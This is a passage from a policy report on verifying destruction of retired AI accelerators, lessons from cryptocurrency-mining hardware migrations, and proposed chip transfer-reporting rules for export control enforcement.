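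Most retired GPUs probably survive, since large cloud companies are the main source of used ones. Custom accelerators such as Google's TPUs are more likely to be shredded, because they depend on the company's own machines and software, so few outsiders could use them. Many would still be powerful enough for export controls to apply.

Resource Recycling reports that equipment owners increasingly want tracking by serial number, compliance documents and carbon emissions data. A cloud company could track its accelerators by serial number at little cost, since it already reads those numbers while the accelerators are running. It might be reluctant to publish totals that let competitors estimate its capacity, but it could have an auditor check them and publish only the percentage of accelerators it accounted for.

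### Destroy or reuse?

Destroying working accelerators is expensive because the owner gives up their resale value. At the network's average of about $5.90 a kilogram, the four Virginia servers would be worth around $3,100 as electronic scrap, less than 2 percent of what the accelerators alone would fetch. An owner who claims to have shredded working A100s either had a particular reason, such as secrecy, or did not shred them. Inspectors should check certificates most closely when the chips still have a high resale value.

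The environmental case for reuse is weaker than it looks. NVIDIA has estimated the emissions from making an eight-GPU H100 baseboard at about 1,300 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 164 kilograms per GPU. An A100 uses up to 400 watts. An H100 uses up to 700 but is more than three times as fast, so it needs only about 220 watts to match an A100 at peak speed. Saving 180 watts comes to nearly 1,600 kilowatt-hours over a year of continuous use. At 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the H100 would save about 630 kilograms a year.

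Matching one A100 takes only about a third of an H100, and manufacturing that third emits around 52 kilograms. With heavy use, the newer chip would make up for those emissions in about a month. It would take longer if the rest of the server were counted, the electricity were cleaner, or the A100 were idle most of the time. Reuse therefore makes the most environmental sense for occasional work or in places with low-carbon power. It also avoids toxic waste, which this calculation leaves out.

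The strongest reason to destroy some chips is security, because nobody can divert a chip that no longer works. But requiring owners to destroy all old accelerators would deprive universities and small cloud companies of cheap equipment and make the remaining chips more valuable to smugglers. A better rule would let owners choose and demand proof only from those who say a chip no longer exists.

### Making destruction verifiable

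In a reliable procedure, the operator would read each accelerator's serial number and UUID electronically before the servers leave the rack, then give the list to the ITAD firm. For modules that no longer respond, the operator would use the printed serial number and any warranty record.

The next step is to count the modules each time they change hands. NAID AAA's optional endorsement for sensitive Australian government material is an existing model. It requires the company to account for containers of material at loading, at unloading and when they go into the shredder. The company must also let the client escort the load and watch its destruction, which must happen the same day. A similar procedure for accelerators would need to count modules instead of containers.

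Workers would then disable each accelerator in front of an independent witness. They would remove the heat sink to check that the processor is there, since a dishonest firm could otherwise sell the processor and destroy an empty board. Next, they would scan the module and punch through the silicon. Someone could also put a working module's label on a dead one, so if a module still runs, the witness should read its serial number electronically before workers destroy it.

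If this took ten minutes per module, and the worker and the witness each cost $50 an hour, labor would cost about $17 per accelerator. The 32 from Virginia would take a little over five hours.

The Australian endorsement also requires shredded electronic media to pass through a 9-millimeter mesh. The silicon in an H100 is about 28 millimeters across, so shredding it to that size would leave roughly ten fragments. Punching the processor before shredding leaves the rest of the module recognizable, so the firm could keep the disabled modules for a month before shredding them, and an auditor could visit at any time that month to look for particular serial numbers.

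The auditor should choose modules by the numbers on the certificates, then ask to see them. An auditor who picks from the shelf won't discover that a module is missing, and NAID AAA audits have this limitation because they sample wiped drives that way. The NIST draft describes the same problem, warning that records of wiped media can't show whether an organization wiped all of its media.

The sample should also be larger than the two drives that NAID AAA auditors pick. If a firm had falsely certified 5 percent of its accelerators, checking two would catch the firm only about 10 percent of the time, while checking 60 would catch it about 95 percent of the time. Auditors could also hide trackers in some loads, but a tracker in a server's case would not follow an accelerator removed from the server.

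Manufacturers could make destruction easier to prove by adding a command that permanently disables a chip and produces a signed confirmation. Owners would have good reason to fear such a command, because an attacker who gained control of it could ruin a whole data center. The command also wouldn't work on chips that are already dead, so someone would still have to remove the heat sink and inspect those chips.

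## What does the trade in cryptocurrency mining machines show?

The trade shows that millions of machines can change countries or owners within months, with no public list of where each one went. This happened after China banned bitcoin mining in 2021 and again after the cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped using mining in 2022. Both cases are only rough guides to AI chips, because mining machines are cheaper, need little networking and could mostly cross borders legally.

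### Single-purpose machines and gaming cards

Miners compete to solve a puzzle by guessing. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's ledger and receives new coins. Each guess is called a hash, and a machine's hash rate is how fast it guesses. Miners first used ordinary processors, then GPUs, then reprogrammable chips and finally chips designed only for mining, according to CryptoSlate's *Cambridge Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index lowers estimate by 14%, revises methodology*.

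Bitcoin mining repeats one short calculation, so a chip built only for that calculation mines far faster and more cheaply than a GPU. Such a chip can't train or run an AI model. Its owner can only mine with it, sell it to another miner or scrap it.

Mining Ethereum required several gigabytes of fast memory, which GPUs have and simple mining chips lack. So most Ethereum miners bought the same cards as video gamers and could sell them to gamers afterward.

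### China's ban of 2021

China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban, from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. The government announced its crackdown in May 2021, and provinces closed mining sites over the following weeks. Dialogue Earth cites an industry expert's estimate that 90 percent of the country's mining centers had gone offline by the end of June.

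The number of machines can only be estimated roughly from their power use, because nobody counted them. ForkLog reports that miners shut off equipment drawing 5.2 gigawatts. A common older machine drew about 1.3 kilowatts and a newer one about 3.3, so miners shut off between 1.6 and 4 million machines. The mining company Bitfury estimated that half of that power had gone to machines too outdated to return to use. On that basis, miners shut off about 2 million older machines and 800,000 newer ones.

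A Financial Times investigation, cited by fDi Intelligence, found that 14 of the largest mining companies had moved more than 2 million machines from China to the United States, Canada, Kazakhstan and Russia by November. That is hard to reconcile with Bitfury's estimate, which implies that only about 800,000 machines would have been worth moving. The companies may have sent old machines to places with very cheap electricity, or counted new ones from Chinese factories.

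The machines are easily damaged if shaken, so packing them was slow, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Cryptocurrency Companies Are Leaving China in ‘Great Mining Migration’* (2021). Forkast describes one shipment of three metric tons from Guangzhou to Maryland. At 15 kilograms per machine, that would be about 200 machines, and moving 2 million would take 10,000 such shipments.

Many owners had nowhere to plug the machines in. Harper explains in *China Banned Bitcoin Mining* that they had to build new sites or rent space in existing ones. An executive of the mining company Poolin told Forkast that Kazakhstan had probably reached the limit of how many miners it could take. Even new machines sat in warehouses for lack of space, according to Cambridge research reported by Unlock Blockchain.

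The usual evidence for where the machines went is the change in each country's share of bitcoin mining. Much of that change occurred because China's 46 percent dropped out of the total, which raises every other country's share even if no machine moves. The table compares this effect with the August figures that CryptoSlate reports from Cambridge's data.

| Country | Share in April 2021 | Share if Chinese machines had only been switched off | Reported share in August 2021 |
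|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8% | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 15.2% | 18.1% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |

More than three-quarters of the increase in the American share would have happened even if no machines had arrived. Machines certainly did arrive, but we can't tell how many from the shares, which would be the same if every country outside China had doubled its mining. Total hash rate is better evidence, and it had returned to its earlier level by about the end of 2021, although new machines accounted for part of the recovery.

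### How Cambridge locates the machines

These shares come from a map run by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF). Most miners join a pool, a group that combines its computing power and splits the rewards. Each miner connects to the pool's server from an IP address, which usually indicates the miner's country. Participating pools add up the hash rate from each country and send the CCAF only the totals. The CCAF assumes that other pools have the same geographic distribution.

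According to CCAF's *Methodology*, three or four pools took part at a time, covering 32 to 38 percent of all bitcoin mining. Most were once headquartered in China, so the sample may have overstated China's share. The map also measures only computing power in use, so it leaves out machines sitting in warehouses, and it does not show who owns any machine.

Miners can hide their location by routing their internet traffic through another country. The mining map from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) long showed sizable mining in Germany and Ireland, where CCAF knew of no meaningful activity. One mining pool's data showed so much mining in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that CCAF spread the excess over other provinces.

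The map's clearest error followed the ban. China's reported share fell almost to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to more than 20 percent in September. CCAF doubts that miners could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. More likely, many had kept mining over the summer and disguised their addresses. If so, the map counted their machines in other countries, and the August shares in the table are too high for at least some of those countries.

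CCAF argues that such disguises matter less in normal times, because a slower connection costs a miner money. The map is also old, since the last sample CCAF lists ends in January 2022. According to the pro-bitcoin website Blocktrainer, Cambridge now warns that some of its data are outdated.

More recent estimates come from Luxor, the industry firm that also tracks used GPUs. Its Hashrate Index ranked China third at the end of October 2025, with 14 percent of the world's bitcoin mining, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025). Reuters attributed the revival to cheap electricity and a data-center boom in some energy-rich provinces. Bitcoin News gives the worldwide total as more than 1,100 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second, so China's share was about 155 exahashes per second. That is well above the 90 that miners switched off in 2021, but newer machines are faster,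 so China may need fewer of them to reach that rate.

At 20 watts for each trillion guesses per second, mining on that scale draws about 3 gigawatts. A banned activity can therefore continue while using as much power as a large city, at least where local officials tolerate it or fail to look. An inspector of AI servers might check a site's electricity supply, but this works only if somebody acts on what the check finds.

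### Ethereum's surplus of GPUs

On September 15, 2022, Ethereum replaced mining with a system in which owners lock up coins as a deposit for the right to confirm transactions. GPU miners around the world lost their main source of mining income that day.

Ethereum's hash rate just before the change was about 900 trillion guesses per second. An older gaming card made about 30 million guesses per second, and a fast one, NVIDIA's RTX 3080, made about 100 million. The network could therefore have contained from 9 to 30 million GPUs, or 15 million if they averaged 60 million guesses per second each. The true number was somewhat lower, because a few companies also sold single-purpose Ethereum machines.

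NVIDIA told investors in August 2022 that it could not accurately quantify how far the decline in cryptocurrency mining had reduced demand for its gaming cards. Shops and distributors sold the same cards to gamers and miners, and receipts did not show which kind of customer had bought them. In May 2022, NVIDIA had paid $5.5 million to settle charges by US securities regulators that it had failed to disclose how much mining had contributed to its gaming sales in fiscal 2018.

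Used RTX 3080s sold for roughly $1,500 during the 2021 shortage and roughly $500 to $600 in autumn 2022. Most of the drop came before September, because cryptocurrency prices had crashed that spring, miners knew the switch was coming, and NVIDIA was about to release faster cards. The price drop therefore can't show how many GPUs miners sold after the switch.

Some miners moved to smaller currencies such as Ethereum Classic, but these paid so little in total that most of the new arrivals soon lost money. Many cards went to gamers through online marketplaces. Others stayed in storage or ended up as parts.

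Few mining rigs became AI servers. A typical rig connected six or more graphics cards to a cheap motherboard, each through a single data lane that carries about one gigabyte per second in each direction. That is enough for mining, but the GPUs in an H100 server exchange data hundreds of times faster. A gaming card from a mining rig can still run a small model on its own.

Mining companies were more successful at moving their sites and skills into AI. CoreWeave began as an Ethereum miner in 2017, started renting out GPUs before Ethereum's switch away from mining, and later filled its data centers with new NVIDIA accelerators. HIVE, a Canadian miner, had bought about 38,000 NVIDIA GPUs, many of them professional models, and began renting some out for AI work.

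Bitcoin miners have since moved into AI too, but they can't reuse their mining machines for it. IREN recorded $638.8 million in write-downs in its 2026 fiscal year, mainly because it retired older mining machines to free power and buildings for AI, according to TheEnergyMag. CleanSpark (2026), another bitcoin miner, now describes itself as a data center developer and has signed a 20-year, $6.6 billion lease for a site in Sandersville. An address that an official knows as a bitcoin farm may therefore hold export-controlled AI chips a year later.

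Retired bitcoin mining machines are hard to track. Mining Store's *Debunking Bitcoin Energy Myths* cites a Cambridge finding that 87 percent of these machines are repurposed, resold or recycled. Like Microsoft's figure for its servers, this number combines reuse and recycling.

### Disputes at the US border

Most bitcoin mining machines come from one Chinese company, Bitmain, and the tariff on them can depend on the country of assembly. US Customs and Border Protection claims about $100 million from IREN for machines imported between April 2024 and February 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *IREN Challenges $100M US Tariff Reassessment Over Bitcoin Miner Imports* (2025). The agency says the machines came from China and were subject to a 25 percent duty. IREN says its supplier declared another origin.

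CleanSpark told investors that its own bill could reach $185 million. It said it had import documents showing a non-Chinese origin and repeated assurances from the seller, and as of September 2025 it had set no money aside. At 25 percent, the two claims cover machines worth about $1.1 billion. Both buyers relied on the seller's account of an event they had not seen, much as buyers of used accelerators do. A factory record for each serial number would help establish where the machine was assembled, though lawyers could still argue over whether assembly determines its origin.

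In August 2025, new tariffs increased the savings from declaring a false origin. They brought the rate to 57.6 percent for Chinese machines and 21.6 percent for those from Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bitcoin News, a difference of about $7,000 on a machine worth $19,600. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs behind many of these increases, and the law firm Troutman reports that the government has since refunded more than $86 billion to importers of all kinds of goods. The ruling does not settle the IREN and CleanSpark disputes, because the 25 percent duty in those cases rests on a different law and is not among the invalid tariffs that Reed Smith lists.

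The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes widespread customs fraud, in which importers misdescribe mining machines or understate their value, and puts the government's loss at up to $10 billion. The IREN and CleanSpark claims together come to less than 3 percent of that. The committee gives no calculation for its estimate. At a 25 percent duty, a $10 billion loss would mean $40 billion of imports, or about 2 million machines at $19,600 each, though the estimate may include other charges.

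The committee also worries that people in China could control machines near American military bases and power grids. It cites a feature that Bitmain acknowledged in 2017, after programmers found that the company's software made each machine contact a Bitmain server every few minutes and send its serial number and internet address. The server could reply with an instruction to stop mining. Bitmain said it had intended the feature to help owners shut down stolen machines, but many owners saw it as a back door. Such a system would also give a manufacturer an up-to-date record of where its products were running, which export officials want for AI chips.

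Homeland Security later investigated whether Bitmain's machines could be used for spying or sabotage, in an operation called Red Sunset. Officials intercepted some imports, took the machines apart and tested their chips and code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Homeland Security thinks Chinese firm's Bitcoin mining chips could be used for espionage*. Bitmain called the allegations "unequivocally false" and denied that it can control machines remotely, according to The Block's *US probes Chinese bitcoin-mining machine giant Bitmain over national security concerns* (2025). The company also said port officials had held its machines for routine communications checks and found nothing suspicious, according to Bitcoin News' *Bitcoin Mining Giant Bitmain Faces US National Security Probe*.

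The dispute reached Congress again in March 2026, when Senator Elizabeth Warren sent the Commerce Department a letter asking what it was doing about Bitmain (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Bitmain supplies a mining company cofounded by President Trump's son Eric. Warren noted that Commerce had blacklisted Sophgo, a Bitmain affiliate, in January 2025, and that investigators had linked an affiliate to the diversion of advanced AI chips. Four days after the letter, two Republican senators proposed a voluntary certificate for mining sites that phase out machines from companies tied to foreign adversaries (Office of Senator Bill Cassidy, *Cassidy, Lummis Introduce Bill to Boost U.S. Digital Asset Mining*, 2026). A site would need to know who made each machine, but not who had owned it before.

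### Comparing mining machines with AI servers

Similar kinds of businesses handle used mining machines and used accelerators. Brokers match buyers with sellers they may never meet, freight companies move the goods by the pallet, and hosting companies run machines they don't own. Mining machines also have serial numbers that few people outside the sale collect.

False descriptions can hide shipments of both mining machines and AI chips. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million worth of AI servers that someone had declared as electric components and tried to send on to another Asian country, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The shipment contained only 30 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*, while the same money would buy more than 600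 bitcoin mining machines at the price Eric Trump's company agreed to pay in 2025.

| | Bitcoin machine | Gaming card used for Ethereum | Eight-GPU AI server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | About $19,600, new, 2025 | $500–600, used, late 2022 | About $400,000, Malaysian seizure |
| Other uses | None | Games, graphics, small AI models | Most AI work |
| Networking | Ordinary internet connection | Ordinary internet connection | Fast links between GPUs for training |
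| Controlled as an advanced AI chip | No | No, for an RTX 3080 | Yes, if its chips meet the thresholds |

The higher price of each AI server justifies more effort both to track it and to hide it. A smuggler can afford a dummy machine or a chartered flight for a $400,000 server, but hardly for a gaming card.

Fewer places are suitable for AI servers than for bitcoin mining machines. A mining machine can run in a shipping container beside a gas well and stop whenever power becomes expensive, while a cloud company renting out accelerators needs steady power, heavy cooling and a good network connection. Large AI installations should therefore be easier to find than mining farms of the same wattage, although a few servers would fit in an ordinary office building.

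Bitcoin miners must send their results to a pool to get paid, which reveals something about them. An AI server can work for a single customer on a private network without sending anything to an outside company. Cambridge's method therefore has no direct equivalent for accelerators.

China's mining ban also pushed machines out of the country. Owners could generally sell them abroad or take them there, and most had no reason to hide the move. US export controls, by contrast, try to keep accelerators out of a country where buyers will pay several times the American price. The mining that continued in China after 2021 is therefore a closer parallel to chip smuggling than the movement of machines abroad, but estimates of its size depend on participants who had good reason to mislead.

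The number of owners matters most for keeping records. If the Financial Times' count is right, the 14 companies that left China moved an average of more than 140,000 machines each, so reports from those companies alone would have covered most of the known movement. Ethereum's GPUs had far more scattered owners, including many people with a few cards at home. Ownership of AI servers is concentrated, like that of the bitcoin machines, when a large cloud company first buys them. It becomes more scattered, like that of Ethereum's GPUs, as dealers divide old stock among small buyers.

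## What would a duty to report every transfer require, and would it work?

A duty to report transfers would require a serial number for every chip, somebody responsible for reporting each transfer, a deadline, and an agency that compares the reports with one another. It would work fairly well against holders who forget to report or who lie alone, but much less well against a seller and a buyer who agree on a false story. Owners would not need permission to sell, as they would under a licensing rule, so honest owners could sell as quickly as they do now.

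### The CNAS draft

The most fully drafted proposal is by Grunewald and Fist, who wrote text for a new section of the EAR. If more than 100 items classified under 4A090 changed location or owner within three months, and a foreign place or company was involved, whoever owned the items before the transfer would have to notify BIS.

The report would include the purchase order, if there is one, and a spreadsheet with a line for each item. Each line would give the serial number, the product name and classification, whether the item is lost, the new owner, the owner or operator of the new site, and the expected dates of the transfer. The draft calls for the most tamper-resistant identifier that somebody can inspect on the device, which favors an electronic number over a sticker.

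The draft would cover some events that current reports miss. A move between two buildings of the same company would count as a location change. A sale or gift would count as an ownership change even if the machine stayed where it was, and a takeover might count too. If the Dublin company sold its servers in Malaysia to a bank, BIS could therefore learn of the sale.

Loans and leases do not count as changes of ownership, but moving leased machines to a new address counts as a change of location. RiCloud's lease of 300 servers to the Taiwanese whisky importer would become reportable if the servers left California for Taiwan, but renting the same servers to a new tenant over the internet would not be reportable. The draft also requires the owner to report a move, even though the owner may not have custody. If an operator trucked leased servers across Johor without telling the leasing company,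 only the leasing company would have a duty to report the move, and it would not know about it.

The draft does not cover sales between two American companies, and it does not mention destruction. An owner that sent 200 modules to a recycler in Thailand would report the new address, and the record would still list the modules there after the recycler had shredded them.

Grunewald and Fist describe the reporting deadline as a month, but their draft text allows until the end of the following month. An owner could report a July 1 sale as late as August 31, 61 days afterward. In the Super Micro case, servers worth $510 million allegedly went to China in about three weeks. If servers move that quickly, a notification would mostly help investigators reconstruct what had happened.

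Grunewald and Fist argue that BIS could adopt the rule under its existing powers and budget. Their argument is convincing for exports and in-country transfers, because BIS already requires reports on some of them. BIS's authority is less certain when a sale changes only the chips' ownership, since the EAR define a transfer as a change in end use or end user. The draft rule is also meant to cover more than exports, but it refers to "exports" in the paragraphs on what to report and when the duty begins. BIS would need to correct that wording, because a Malaysian dealer selling to another firm in Malaysia could argue that the duty did not apply.

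### Does 100 mean 100 chips or 800?

Grunewald and Fist modeled their draft on the reporting rule for thermal cameras, which also starts above 100 items. Cameras are easy to count, but 4A090 covers both complete computers and the assemblies inside them. An owner could move 100 GPUs in three months without a report if BIS counted cards or modules, 800 if it counted eight-GPU servers, and 7,200 if it counted NVIDIA's rack-sized systems, which contain 72 GPUs each.

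The 64 servers in the Dublin company's sale would be below the threshold if BIS counted servers, but their 512 modules would be far above it. The shipment that Malaysia intercepted in October 2026 contained only 30 servers, so it too would need a report only if BIS counted modules. At the price sellers in Shenzhen were asking in December, 100 B300 servers would sell for $300 million.

BIS could avoid the problem by counting accelerators however they are packaged, or by adding up their TPP, as the control on data centers that serve Chinese companies already does. A threshold of 1.6 million TPP would allow an owner to move about 101 H100s, 44 B200s or 320 A100s. The threshold should also cover loose chips under 3A090, which the draft leaves out. Otherwise an owner could move any number of processors that repairers take off dead boards.

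Any threshold also gives owners a reason to split their shipments. Someone with five companies could move 100 items through each of them every three months. BIS would have to add up the transfers of companies under common ownership, which it can do only if it knows who owns them.

### Directories and registers

Yonadav Shavit had proposed a broader record in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on how governments could verify limits on training large AI models. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) To prevent anyone from secretly collecting enough chips for a forbidden training run, the plan includes a directory of who owns each chip from production onward. Data-center operators would report transfers and accept occasional inspections, while individuals with a few chips might be exempt.

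A directory meant to enforce a limit on training would have to include domestic sales, since a company could break the limit without exporting anything. It would also need evidence beyond the owner's word that chips had been destroyed. Leases matter less in Shavit's scheme because inspectors would also examine what the chips had computed.

Grunewald and Fist proposed a chip registry in 2023, and they call their newer draft a leaner version of that work. They note that Mitt Romney, then a senator, raised a similar idea at a hearing in April 2024. That month, Romney and three other senators published a framework under which companies that sell or rent out large amounts of AI hardware would report large purchases and heavy use. It would have covered domestic sales and rentals but would not have tracked chips to their second or third owners. The undated memo to the Commerce Department goes further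 by combining chip registration with transfer reports.

The United States briefly had a related duty. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that owned very large computing clusters, including each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s in one data center. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished a rule that would have required quarterly reports. Officials would have learned where the largest clusters were, but a company could still have sold 5,000 chips without reporting the buyer.

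### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check the location of exported chips. The original version would also have required exporters to tell BIS if a chip stopped confirming that it was outside the countries of concern, according to Grunewald and Fist. That duty would have applied only when something appeared to be wrong, so it would not have created a record of lawful resales.

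In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act that would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for covered chips sent to or within a foreign country (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Commerce could require "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site. It could instead choose another method, such as location checks over a network, so the act might not lead to regular inventories abroad.

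Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that "periodic" does not mean random and that buyers could prepare for a scheduled visit. The alleged relabeling in the Super Micro case supports that objection. Commerce could still audit at random times, since the quoted wording does not forbid it.

The table compares the proposals. Where Shavit's paper leaves a point open, the entry gives what the directory would need in order to work.

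| | Shavit's directory | Senators' framework | CNAS draft | Chip Security Act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Chip owners | Sellers and renters of hardware | Owner before the transfer | Left to Commerce |
| What | Data-center chips and their owners | Large purchases and heavy use | More than 100 items in three months | Possibly inventories at approved sites |
| When | At each transfer | Not fixed | By the end of the next month | Periodically, if Commerce chooses inventories |
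| Domestic sales | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Leases | Less important | Yes | Only if the machines move | Not specified |
| Destruction | Yes, with proof | No | No | No |

The act's chances of becoming law depend on the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures to the defense bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

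Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval was needed, endorsed the chip measures on December 3, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The version Faisal describes would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

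The Chip Security Act is not yet confirmed to be in the final text of the defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated December 8. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) describes the bill's limits on chip sales to China but does not mention the act. Even if the act is included, Congress must still pass the bill and the president must sign it. If the one-year deadline survives and he signs in December 2026, Commerce could wait until December 2027 to impose the duty.

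### Reconciling 10,000 accelerators

Reports become much more useful when an agency can compare them. Suppose an operator has received 10,000 accelerators. It still holds 6,200, has passed 3,000 on to a buyer, and has had a recycler destroy 500. The number it cannot explain is:

U = R − H − P − D

Here *R* is the number received, *H* the number held, *P* the number passed on and *D* the number destroyed. That leaves 10,000 − 6,200 − 3,000 − 500 = 300 accelerators.

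Many of the 300 may have an innocent explanation. At a site with 10,000 GPUs, about 105 could be away for repair at any time if replacements took six weeks. Another 60 might be on a truck that left on the last day of the reporting period. The ledger therefore needs entries for repairs and goods in transit, which here would reduce the gap to 135. It would be risky for BIS to ignore gaps below 1 percent, because 100 accelerators would be worth $37.5 million at Shenzhen's December price for B300s.

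A dishonest operator would try to hide the 300 by changing one of the other numbers. The table shows which false entries another company's report would expose.

| False entry | Report that contradicts it | When the lie survives |
|---|---|---|
| 9,700 received | The supplier reported sending 10,000 | The supplier also lies |
| 3,300 passed on | The buyer reported receiving 3,000 | The buyer is a front, or confirms chips it never got |
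| 800 destroyed | The recycler reported destroying 500 | The recycler issues a false certificate |
| 6,500 still held | None | Nobody inspects the site |

A company lying without another company's help would do best to claim that the missing chips are still in its building, since no other company has to report on them. Inspectors would have to check that claim in person, but a fairly small sample could be enough. If 300 of the 6,500 listed modules are missing, or 4.6 percent, checking 64 chosen at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The inspectors must also be able to tell a listed module from a decoy.

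If the buyer agrees to confirm 3,300 accelerators, the operator's ledger balances, but the buyer now has to account for 300 chips it never received. It must either lie in turn or find another accomplice. Eventually the missing chips may be listed under a company that closes. BIS could look for this pattern by checking new companies that have few staff but list thousands of accelerators.

The ledger should also list serial numbers, since totals alone would miss any substitutions.

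The CNAS draft would provide only part of this comparison, because the buyer reports nothing until it transfers the chips itself. BIS could require the buyer to confirm receipt within, say, ten days, and keep the seller on record as the holder until it does. Sellers would then have a reason to chase buyers who did not confirm. BIS would also have to count the chips already abroad when the duty begins. An operator that left 300 of them out of its first inventory could later sell them without creating a gap in the records, unless the supplier's old sales files showed how many it had bought.

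### Liars, small dealers and owners abroad

Many smugglers would lie or fail to report, but their suppliers might report honestly. In the Tampa case, the distributor Bitworks sold the accelerators to Janford Realtor before they allegedly went to China. If the duty had covered domestic sales, Bitworks' supplier would have reported the chips it sold to Bitworks. Bitworks would then have had to name Janford Realtor as the new owner or explain why it no longer had the chips.

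The CNAS draft leaves out domestic sales, so the first person required to report under it would have been one of the alleged smugglers. It would have had the same weakness in the Houston case, because straw buyers allegedly told some sellers that the chips would stay in the United States. A register meant to catch such schemes has to begin with the manufacturer's first sale, even if that sale is domestic.

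A reporting duty would also make some cases easier to prove. Prosecutors now have to show where the chips went and what the seller knew. With a register, they could instead show that an owner signed a false statement or failed to file a required one. If a module turned up in Shenzhen, investigators could use its serial number to find the last company that reported owning it.

Small dealers are right that reporting would cost them more per chip than it would cost large sellers, because they lack the software large sellers have. Grunewald and Fist reply that small dealers sell few enough machines to report them by hand. The direct cost would be low. If a dealer paid someone $50 an hour to start 101 used H100 servers and read their numbers, at half an hour each, the labor would cost about $2,500, while the servers would sell for at least $15 million. Learning the rules and hiring a lawyer would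 probably cost more. BIS could reduce that burden by offering a short online form and letting dealers forward the integrator's parts list for sealed machines.

A higher threshold would protect more small dealers but make it easier to divide shipments to stay under it. One compromise is to let small sellers report once a year, with the same serial numbers, instead of exempting them.

Foreign owners are harder to reach. Grunewald and Fist argue that dealers abroad would comply because failing to report would violate the EAR. BIS could fine them, blacklist them, and advise NVIDIA and other companies to cut them off. These threats should work on a hosting firm that wants new servers every year but would have little effect on a company set up for one purchase.

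Host governments could help with such companies, since they can search warehouses and question directors, but they would want something in return. Malaysia has asked the United States who is importing NVIDIA's advanced chips, so giving it access to entries about sites in Malaysia might persuade it to enforce the duty there.

### Could BIS use the data and protect it?

A register of AI chips would be a small database. If owners reported four million transfers a year, an ordinary computer could store and sort them.

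The hard part would be following up on errors. Suppose the four million transfers arrived in 20,000 reports and 2 percent of the reports did not match. BIS would have 400 cases to investigate, compared with the roughly 1,500 end-use checks of all kinds it does each year. Someone would have to dismiss the typing mistakes quickly, and BIS already has trouble keeping track of its open cases.

Grunewald and Fist are therefore too optimistic when they suggest that BIS could run the system without more money. BIS could receive spreadsheets on its current budget, but comparing them takes software and staff. In the same paper, they support raising the agency's budget from $191 million to $313 million and cite a think tank's recommendation of $25 million for better technology and more analysts. A form that rejected unknown serial numbers and matched sellers' reports with buyers' would save much of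 the manual work.

The database would also be worth stealing. Smugglers could use it to find small companies that own old A100s, and competitors could use it to see how fast a rival is growing. A hostile military could use the addresses to choose targets, although it could find the largest data centers without them.

The CNAS draft would have companies email their spreadsheets to a shared BIS address, so anyone who got into that mailbox could read every owner's reports. The Washington Post reported in October 2006 that attackers working through Chinese servers had broken into BIS's computers, forcing the agency to replace hundreds of workstations.

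A secure website would be safer than email. BIS could also store owners' names separately from serial numbers and addresses, and let analysts look up only one chip at a time unless a supervisor approved a larger search. These limits would slow investigations somewhat, but they would reduce the damage from a single stolen password. Companies would still have to trust the government with information they now keep to themselves, and some foreign companies would have good reason not to trust it.

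### What the industry says

Chipmakers have mostly argued against tracking mechanisms, and their arguments apply only partly to transfer reports. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the Chip Security Act's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That may be a fair concern about software that must prove where a chip is, but it is hard to apply to transfer reports that list serial numbers and buyers' names in a spreadsheet, since manufacturers already use such records for warranties.

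Even the technical objection is disputed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, gave to MIT Technology Review. Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that the company could implement the measures. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection is not independent evidence.

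*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that NVIDIA and AMD were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the defense bill's chip provisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who objected to NVIDIA's influence, supports all three measures and has said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

NVIDIA's own products have weakened the argument about cost. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. On November 30, 2026, it said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to adopt the software, which can track processors for US government audits, according to Faisal. Those operators could presumably use it to automate much of an inventory. The announcement named only neoclouds, not the ordinary businesses and dealers that handle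 many used chips.

### Penalties, rewards and deposits

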